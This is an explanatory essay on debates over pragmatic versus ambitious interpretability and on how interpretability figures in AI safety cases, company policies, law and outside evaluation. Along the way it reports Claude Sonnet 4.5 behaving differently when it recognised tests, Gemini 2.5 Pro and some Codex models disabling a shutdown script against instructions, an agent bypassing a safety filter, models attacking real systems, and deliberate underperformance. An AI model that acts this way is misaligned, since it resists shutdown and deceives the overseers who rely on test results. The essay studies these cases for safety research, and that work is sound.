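Smith and colleagues, who include Neel Nanda, want to reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody can experiment on such a system yet, so they work backwards from it. They first choose an intermediate goal that would clearly help, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task, which they can measure on a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star.

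Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in some of Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them. The North Star here is for models to stop acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress the recognition in an existing model. Smith and colleagues say the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that SAE features did not beat it despite the field's large investment in them. The researchers who did this work partly repaired a safety test that had stopped working, even though they understood very little about how Sonnet recognised tests.

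A proxy task can also mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector might react only when a model writes that it ought to lie. It would do well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that lies without writing this. Smith and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep checking whether a task still measures progress toward the goal, and to replace it if it doesn't.

They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. In one of their own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and in some runs it did so even though the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. But the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of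 two instructions came first, and it always complied once the prompt said that the shutdown took priority over everything else. The team never needed to examine an activation. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.)

The approach allows researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they have to find a task that confirms what they discovered. Correctly predicting what an intervention will do is enough. If there is nothing to confirm, they may extend the time once and should then move on.

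This advice comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and much more once the team asked what they were useful for. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but they did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

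### Why the team gave up on complete reverse engineering

Smith and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that a near-complete account of a large model is far out of reach:

- **Superposition.** Features may share neurons, and a single feature may also be spread over several layers.
- **Errors that persist.** Larger dictionaries keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their errors. The errors therefore contain real structure, and the team sees no sign that they will disappear.
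- **Self-repair.** When researchers remove a component, others often take over its job. The drop in performance then understates what the component normally does.
- **Long runs.** A model that works as an agent writes thousands of tokens, picks each one partly at random and calls outside tools. Circuit methods mostly explain how a model computes one token, so explaining a whole run is a much larger task.
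- **Cost.** Researchers can train models that are easier to read, but not cheaply enough for a frontier model.

They conclude from this that networks have some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the readable part, and they are willing to leave much of the tail unexplained. Leaving it unexplained would rule out using interpretability to certify that a model has no hidden problems, since a problem could be in the tail. The gap matters less to an investigator who wants to know why a model did a particular thing.

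The team wants some ambitious work to continue. It calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several, and thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda was blunter and told him that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

The case for useful tools depends partly on timing. Smith and colleagues want research to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. They also assume that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. Someone who expects AGI to take longer or to be very different has more reason to pursue basic science, although it is hard to know which findings would still apply.

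It is also unclear whether too many people were doing ambitious work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability. Smith and colleagues think most of the field prefers curiosity-driven science, but they admit they can't easily tell how much of it aims at complete reverse engineering.

### The ambitious reply

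Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and a wrong explanation can fit it. A debugger shows the program's state directly and exposes assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Gao thinks a mechanistic account of a model would similarly help researchers answer questions that are hard to resolve by watching its behaviour, such as whether it is scheming.

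He also argues that if developers fix a problem without knowing why the fix works, they can't tell when it will stop working in future models. For example, nobody knows whether the recipe for Sonnet 4.5's steering vector will suppress recognition of tests in a model that represents that recognition differently. Someone who understood the mechanism would have a better chance of predicting the failure.

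Gao's evidence that complete explanations are possible comes largely from models trained to be easy to interpret. In November 2025, he and other OpenAI researchers described small transformers trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero. In an ordinary model whose residual stream has 2,000 numbers per token, each neuron takes all 2,000 as input. If only one weight in a thousand can be non-zero, each neuron takes about two, and a person can follow the connections.

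One of these models has to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit detects that a token is a quotation mark and records whether it is single or double. An attention head at the end of the text then finds the opening mark and copies its type, so the model outputs the matching mark. To test the explanation, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit's few connections, the model failed.

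This is a much stricter test than most explanations of ordinary models have passed. But the task is tiny, and the researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. They also tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that readable circuits in the first could explain the second. If this worked at scale, researchers could explain a frontier model without having to build it out of sparse parts. The results so far show that some networks have complete explanations for narrow tasks. This counters the claim that such explanations are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that a frontier model has one.

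Others object to the way pragmatic researchers choose their projects. One reader told Smith and colleagues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Another participant in the discussion answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements.

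A blog post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, complains more specifically that pragmatic researchers compare internal methods, which take many resources, with text-only methods that take few. The methods that do better in this comparison stay in use, but they may not be the ones that produce understanding. This is a problem when researchers use a current model as a proxy for a future one. Reading the chain of thought solved the Gemini case, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a method that does worse than reading today could be the only one that works later.

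Smith and colleagues' partial answer is to restrict the task. For example, to imitate a future model whose outputs people can't judge, researchers could leave a current model's outputs unread and show them only to a weaker model. The comparison would then favour methods suited to the future problem, but only if researchers had guessed correctly what that problem will be.

### Anthropic's new priorities

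Anthropic's team used to have the most ambitious agenda of any company. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey describes it as an attempt to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The company's work on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs was part of this agenda.

Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two priorities are to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, both during training and in use, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has had several incidents to explain, including attacks by its models on real systems, and Lindsey says there is a growing need to explain such causes to the public in terms people can follow.

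The team is keeping two kinds of basic research. The first is on how models think, at several levels of abstraction. A statement such as "the model treats this situation as a test" is more abstract than a list of active features, and it may be more useful to an investigator even if nobody can derive it from the features. The second is on generalisation, or how training on one set of examples changes a model's behaviour in situations the examples don't cover. Developers need this knowledge to anticipate problems such as emergent misalignment.

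The two companies arrived at similar priorities for somewhat different reasons. Google DeepMind's team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work. Lindsey cites growing demand for safety work, because models reveal less in their written reasoning and have done more that needs investigating. Anthropic's change is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's that full understanding is impossible, since a team can believe in a long-term project and still put it aside to investigate an incident.

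The teams also work differently. According to Smith and colleagues, Lindsey's group picks an interesting question and tries features, probes and steering until it finds the answer. Lindsey uses measurable tasks as a final check and is wary of relying on them earlier. Smith and colleagues consider the group unusually successful but doubt most researchers could work with so few checks on their work.

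### The argument that neurons are already readable

Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for full understanding. He helped find the original examples of superposition at OpenAI, but he now thinks he and his colleagues misread them. His working hypothesis is that a model's neurons are already its interpretable units, so researchers can study them directly without training a second network to untangle them.

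His first piece of evidence comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which researchers found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, reports his new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to spread its output over several unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He has never seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

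In the most informative experiment, he retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no readable neurons. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added newer design features that help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, rather than packing in more unrelated ones as superposition would predict. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

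For language models, the change since 2023 is striking. In that year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B give these estimates:

| Neurons in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
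|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

A neuron in this kind of model can be positive or negative, and the percentages count each side, or "pole", separately. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns that branch off from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's training history connects these patterns, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think they were unrelated.

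Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once, which supports part of this argument. Cammarata gives an example of why the output matters. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

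### What readable neurons leave unexplained

The rise from 1.7% to about 90% overstates how much neurons have changed, because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed. Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job for a neuron. With enough imagination, a person can find a relationship between almost any two topics, so a blind comparison would help. Judges could see pairs of texts that activate the same neuron, mixed with pairs in which each text activates a different neuron, and say which pairs belong together.

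Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model either. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions can be perpendicular there, so many of the neurons' outputs must overlap. Some overlap may be useful, because related neurons can push in similar directions. But the forced overlap is compatible with Linsefors's view that superposition occurs in the residual stream, not among the neurons. Cammarata's strongest evidence also comes from an image classifier, which has far fewer things to represent than a model that predicts any kind of text.

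The main objection is that a list of neurons with sensible descriptions does not explain what the model does with them. Suppose a behaviour depends on a chain of ten neurons, and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one. If those chances are independent, they have only a 35% chance of understanding the whole chain. Even with a 97% chance for each neuron, the chance for the whole chain is 74%. Real behaviours may involve hundreds of neurons as well as attention heads, many of them working in parallel, so researchers also have to explain how their effects combine.

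Published neuron circuits are still fairly simple. Arora and colleagues at Transluce traced circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects and for finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Nobody has used neuron circuits to explain why an agent bypassed a safety filter after working for hours. Cammarata's argument mainly addresses superposition, the first of the obstacles that Smith and colleagues listed. Self-repair and long runs would still be obstacles even if every neuron had one clear function.

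Several researchers responded sceptically to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Nobody can measure this percentage, but *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, illustrates the difficulty of understanding models with a collection of uninterpreted ones that have fewer than 1,500 parameters. A person can read every weight in such a model and still not know what algorithm it uses. Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

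Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far and says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on modern language models. There is also commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

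### Other research orientations

Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations. Besides the pragmatic and ambitious ones, they are:

| Orientation | What it studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | How abilities form during training | Finding the checkpoint at which induction heads appear |
| Across time | Which earlier causes produced a behaviour | Tracing a bad habit to particular training texts |
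| Introspective | What models can report about their own internals | Natural language autoencoders |
| Automated | How AI systems can do the research | Agents that audit a model or label its features |

Developmental studies can serve either goal. Cammarata uses developmental evidence for an ambitious claim when he follows a neuron during training from "iy" to "do it yourself". Other researchers look for sudden changes during training with a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes the volume of nearby weight settings that perform within a small margin ε of the current one. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, which is a sign of a simpler solution. A jump in λ can show that the model has learned something new, but researchers still have to find out what.

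Introspective methods produce explanations in ordinary language, though these can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions from their natural language autoencoders became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. Some descriptions revealed traits the model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation.

Automation matters most to researchers who seek full understanding, because they have so much to examine. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons across its 64 layers, or 3.3 million poles. At one minute per pole, a person would need about 27 working years to look at them all. Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments at this scale. People would then need a way to check the agents' explanations without repeating all the work.

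### Evidence that would favour each side

Smith and colleagues want to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on real tasks, and its supporters could accept that test. They might explain a complicated behaviour in a frontier model in terms of neurons or circuits, then use the explanation to predict what the model will do in new situations. The result would favour the ambitious side if these predictions were clearly better than those of people who could only vary the prompt and read the model's outputs and written reasoning. It would favour the pragmatic side if the predictions were no better, even if every neuron in the explanation had a convincing label.

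Researchers could also measure how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained as they put in more effort. They could keep the parts they understand, replace the rest with average values, and test how well the model still performs on difficult tasks. If performance rose steadily towards the original level as tools improved, complete explanations would look achievable. If it levelled off well below that, the likely reason would be the messy tail that Smith and colleagues describe. The case for seeking full understanding would also be stronger if sparse models needed much less compute, or if researchers could reliably link them to ordinary models.

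The pragmatic side expects simple methods to remain useful as models improve. Researchers can test this by checking whether the same method for suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested works on each new model. If it does, they can do important safety work without knowing the mechanism. Gao's argument about future models will look much stronger if the method fails and only researchers who understand the mechanism can repair it.

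## What part does interpretability play in risk management and law?

Companies have to decide whether to release a model while researchers disagree about how much of it anyone can explain. They use risk management, which has five steps: identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, reduce the risk, monitor what remains, and decide whether to go ahead. Evidence from inside the model can help at every step, but some steps require much more reliable evidence than others.

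A company that plans to use a model as a coding agent in its own safety research could look for risks by checking which features became more active during training. One of these features might point to a problem that nobody had listed, and if the lead is false, the company loses only the time spent checking it.

Estimating the risk is harder because the company needs a probability, and no current method can derive one from the model's activations. If a feature for deception is active in 2% of transcripts, the chance that the model is deceiving anyone could be far from 2%. Internal evidence is more useful for checking other estimates. For example, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested to see how far its good scores could be trusted.

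If engineers retrain the model to reduce the risk, they need to know whether they have removed the bad behaviour or only hidden it, and ordinary tests may not show which. Monitoring the model in use is less demanding, because a person can check each alarm before anyone acts on it.

The decision whether to release a model depends on how different the evidence would look if the model were dangerous. If a deception probe would miss half of all deceptive models, a negative result is a weak reason to release a model.

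### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad interactions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Suppose also that 100 out of 1,000,000 interactions are bad.

| | Bad interactions | Good interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. A company that banned every flagged user would punish about 105 innocent people for each guilty one.

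The same detector is valuable for choosing which interactions to review. A flagged interaction is about 94 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. At two minutes each, one person would need about 336 hours to review the flagged interactions and more than 33,000 hours to review every interaction. A second detector could shorten the work further. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag about 90 of the real cases and 100 of the false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both follow their probes with a second check that uses more compute.

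The detector is much weaker as proof of safety. It misses five of every 100 bad interactions, which could be too many if each might cause a disaster. The 95% was also measured on examples the developers already had. If the detector catches only half of some new kind of attack, it misses 50 of every 100, and its output would not reveal the drop.

The same problem affects an audit of a whole model. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would find 95% of such flaws, the chance falls to about 0.6%, but if it would find only half, the chance falls only to about 5%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for accidental flaws in a frontier model. Repeating the audit may not help much, because if the method misses a flaw for a systematic reason, it will probably miss it again.

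### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our research", the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write safety cases. The format makes weak points easier to find because readers can check what each piece of evidence supports and whether the claim would hold without it.

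In November 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published sketches of three possible safety cases for models capable enough to undermine their own tests. One relies on mechanistic interpretability and goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers split the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders or a similar method.
2. They find the "features of high concern", such as the intention to carry out a harmful plan.
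3. They watch these features whenever the company or its customers use the model. If the features activate more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
4. The features almost never activate, so the model is probably not carrying out harmful plans.

The second step is the weakest. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how researchers would find these features at all. Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts on which it is active, but the third step guarantees that these features almost never activate in ordinary use. The autoencoder may also fail to learn such a feature. If the feature is active on one token in a billion, a training set of 8 billion tokens contains about eight examples, so a dictionary entry for it would barely reduce the autoencoder's training loss.

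Researchers could add stories about scheming to the training text, or use models with planted flaws. But they might find a feature for reading about a harmful plan, which may differ from the one that is active when the model is itself planning harm. Goldowsky-Dill also considers tracing bad outcomes back to the features that caused them, but this only works if the model has already produced some. A feature missing from one dictionary may also appear in another.

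False alarms could also trigger the withdrawal rule. A feature that activates wrongly once in a million interactions would do so 1,000 times in a billion, far more than a handful. The company would have to withdraw a harmless model or have people review each activation first. If it chose review, the model's safety would depend on the reviewers' judgement as well as on the feature.

*Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post that introduces Grosse's work, quotes his statement that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Only one of the sketches requires finding features. Of the other two, one relies on AI control, meaning restrictions and monitoring designed to hold even if the model is trying to cause harm, and the second relies on an analysis of what the model's training rewarded.

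Anthropic has since written real arguments of this kind about its own models, and interpretability has had a smaller part in them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. According to a summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine routes to catastrophic harm. He found that the traditional approach, which treats capability, alignment and control as three separate pillars, was inadequate for current models. Without monitoring, those models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", so their developers could not rely on the argument that they were too weak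 to cause harm.

In the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability" as support for the claim that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment. The claim also rested on the model's unreliability at complex tasks, its awareness of being tested, the faithfulness of its written reasoning and exercises with model organisms. If the interpretability work turned out to be wrong, the claim would be weaker but would still have other support, unlike the conclusion of Grosse's sketch.

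Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more elaborate structure, with eight numbered claims supporting its conclusion about misaligned models. One claim is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It is supported by four subclaims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training that these models received, and the alignment assessment, which includes findings about the models' internals. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often, and are better at acting covertly, than it believes. Internal evidence could reduce both uncertainties, which may be a more realistic use for it than proving that a model has no bad intentions.

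### What companies have promised

Anthropic has written more about interpretability in its safety policies than any other company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and interpretability appears only in Anthropic's own plans.

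The plan applies to a threshold called automated R&D. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic plans to conduct systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", and to red-team its auditing methods. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

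The recommendations for the industry set a stricter standard for the conclusion but allow more ways to support it. At the same threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The suggested support includes restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate people. Evidence from a model's internals could help show that it lacks these inclinations, but a developer could follow the recommendation without examining any activations.

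Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that the company describes as goals rather than hard commitments, used to include a more specific goal for alignment assessments, with a deadline of 1 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company aimed to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It was highly confident of achieving the other parts of the goal but only moderately confident about interpretability, partly because applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

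Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October while it considered which goals work best for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments with model organisms less extensively than it had intended. The statement about system cards shows that Anthropic uses the methods regularly, but not that they revealed anything behavioural tests would have missed, which was the harder part of the goal. The Roadmap has no replacement goal for interpretability, although the plan in the scaling policy still stands.

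An earlier version of the scaling policy came closer to requiring a safety case. If a model crossed a threshold for automated research, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main misalignment risks and how it had reduced them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it found a crossing increasingly hard to rule out and published a sabotage report anyway. Regular risk reports have since replaced that requirement. Neither arrangement makes release conditional on a particular internal test.

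Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves room for interpretability as a research goal. The February 2025 version gave automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an example of protection against deceptive models. It stated that models able to reason effectively in ways people cannot monitor might require further measures, which researchers were still developing. Methods that read activations are an obvious candidate for such measures, particularly now that models do more without writing out their reasoning.

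The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses mainly on capabilities. It sets thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and ties safeguards to them. Developers usually measure such capabilities by testing a model's behavior, so interpretability is of little use at this stage, except perhaps for detecting a model that is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI is also researching monitors that read activations, but it does not require them before a model's release.

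### Laws and standards

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks like these as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The frameworks rarely require evidence from a model's internals, which may help explain why the laws don't require it either.

The table compares the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, SB 53, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, which an expert panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio wrote.

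| Text | Force | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal duty | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Voluntary way to show compliance | Signatories use state-of-the-art evaluations; the examples include benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms, but not interpretability |
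| SB 53 | Legal duty | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | Recommendation | Organisations explain, validate and document their models |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Research goal | A federal programme to advance interpretability, AI control and robustness |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | None | Reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations |

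A company can meet both legal duties in the table without mechanistic evidence. The EU duty could expand, because the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. For example, if a method that examines model internals became a standard way to detect deliberate underperformance, a developer that ignored it might struggle to show that its evaluations were up to date. SB 53 instead requires a company to follow what it has published. But Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so its plan to use interpretability is not automatically a legal obligation.

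Some laws require transparency or explanation, but this is not a demand to examine the model's internal workings. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses can meet much of this requirement.

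The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan after an AI system gives them a low score. The bank might explain that the score counted for most of the decision, that high debts and a short credit history had lowered it, and that an employee had reviewed the result. This would be more useful to the applicant than even a perfectly accurate list of active neurons, because they could use it to correct a mistake or challenge the refusal.

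Such an explanation can meet the legal requirement and still be wrong about how the system reached its decision. For instance, the credit history may only have correlated with what the system actually used. Interpretability could help a regulator or court check the bank's account, but the right itself does not depend on that check.

NIST's framework comes closest to describing the subject of this research. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose. Researchers in this field would use "interpretability" for something nearer to NIST's definition of explainability. The framework is voluntary, and it suggests managing the risk from a lack of explainability with descriptions suited to the user's role and knowledge. An organisation could follow that advice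 with a plain account of how its system works.

US federal policy treats interpretability mainly as a subject for research. The AI Action Plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposed a programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency. More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and concerns who examines the models, and an evaluator could fulfil it with behavioural tests alone.

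### What outside evaluators can see

When a company reports that its model showed no sign of hidden deception, regulators and customers have to rely on somebody who can check the claim. An evaluator can often check a behavioural result by sending the model similar prompts. To check an internal result, the evaluator needs white-box access, which means being able to read the model's activations on prompts they choose, and usually to change those activations too. They also need the probe or dictionary that the company used and the examples it was built from. Otherwise they can't tell whether a deception probe is responding to deception or to the wording of its training examples.

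Under its scaling policy, Anthropic promises reviewers much less than this. It commits to giving them its risk report with minimal redactions and expects to spend some time answering their questions. A full external review is required if the report covers models past the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits information that is important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body that also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a public or private review of all or part of any report. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, so they can object that an interpretability result looks unconvincing, but the policy gives them no right to repeat the experiment.

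METR has done most of the published reviews of Anthropic's reports. In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) used some non-public evidence from Anthropic and its own measurements of the model's abilities. The August report received a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

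Evaluators have had better access to written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are more informative than the summaries customers often see. But internal evidence is most needed when a model's written reasoning leaves out what drove its answer, and in that case neither the evaluator nor the developer can find the missing factor by reading the full text.

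In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team deeper, "employee-like access", aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and no equity in the company. The arrangement's value for checking internal evidence depends on whether the team can use the tools that Anthropic's own researchers use to read and change activations.

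The assessments METR published three weeks later show both the benefit and the limits of such access. They concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so they do not test any claim about a model's internals. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it harder to make that objection.

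However, readers still cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Companies might also withhold interpretability results, since details of a model's internals may reveal how the company trained it, and details of a monitor may help people evade it.

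A company can give evaluators white-box access without handing over a copy of its weights, which it has good reasons to protect. It could run a remote service like the National Deep Inference Fabric's inside its own building, record what the evaluators do and prevent them from downloading the weights. The evaluators would choose the prompts and interventions, because examples chosen by the company could hide the cases where a method fails. OpenAI's plan to have Goodfire and Transluce work on its premises could provide this kind of access, and both organisations have the skills to use it.

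The EU AI Act offers another possible route. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to include activations, but the Commission's power to request access does not give evaluators a routine right to it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access, including what evaluators need to see, who pays them and how to protect their independence.
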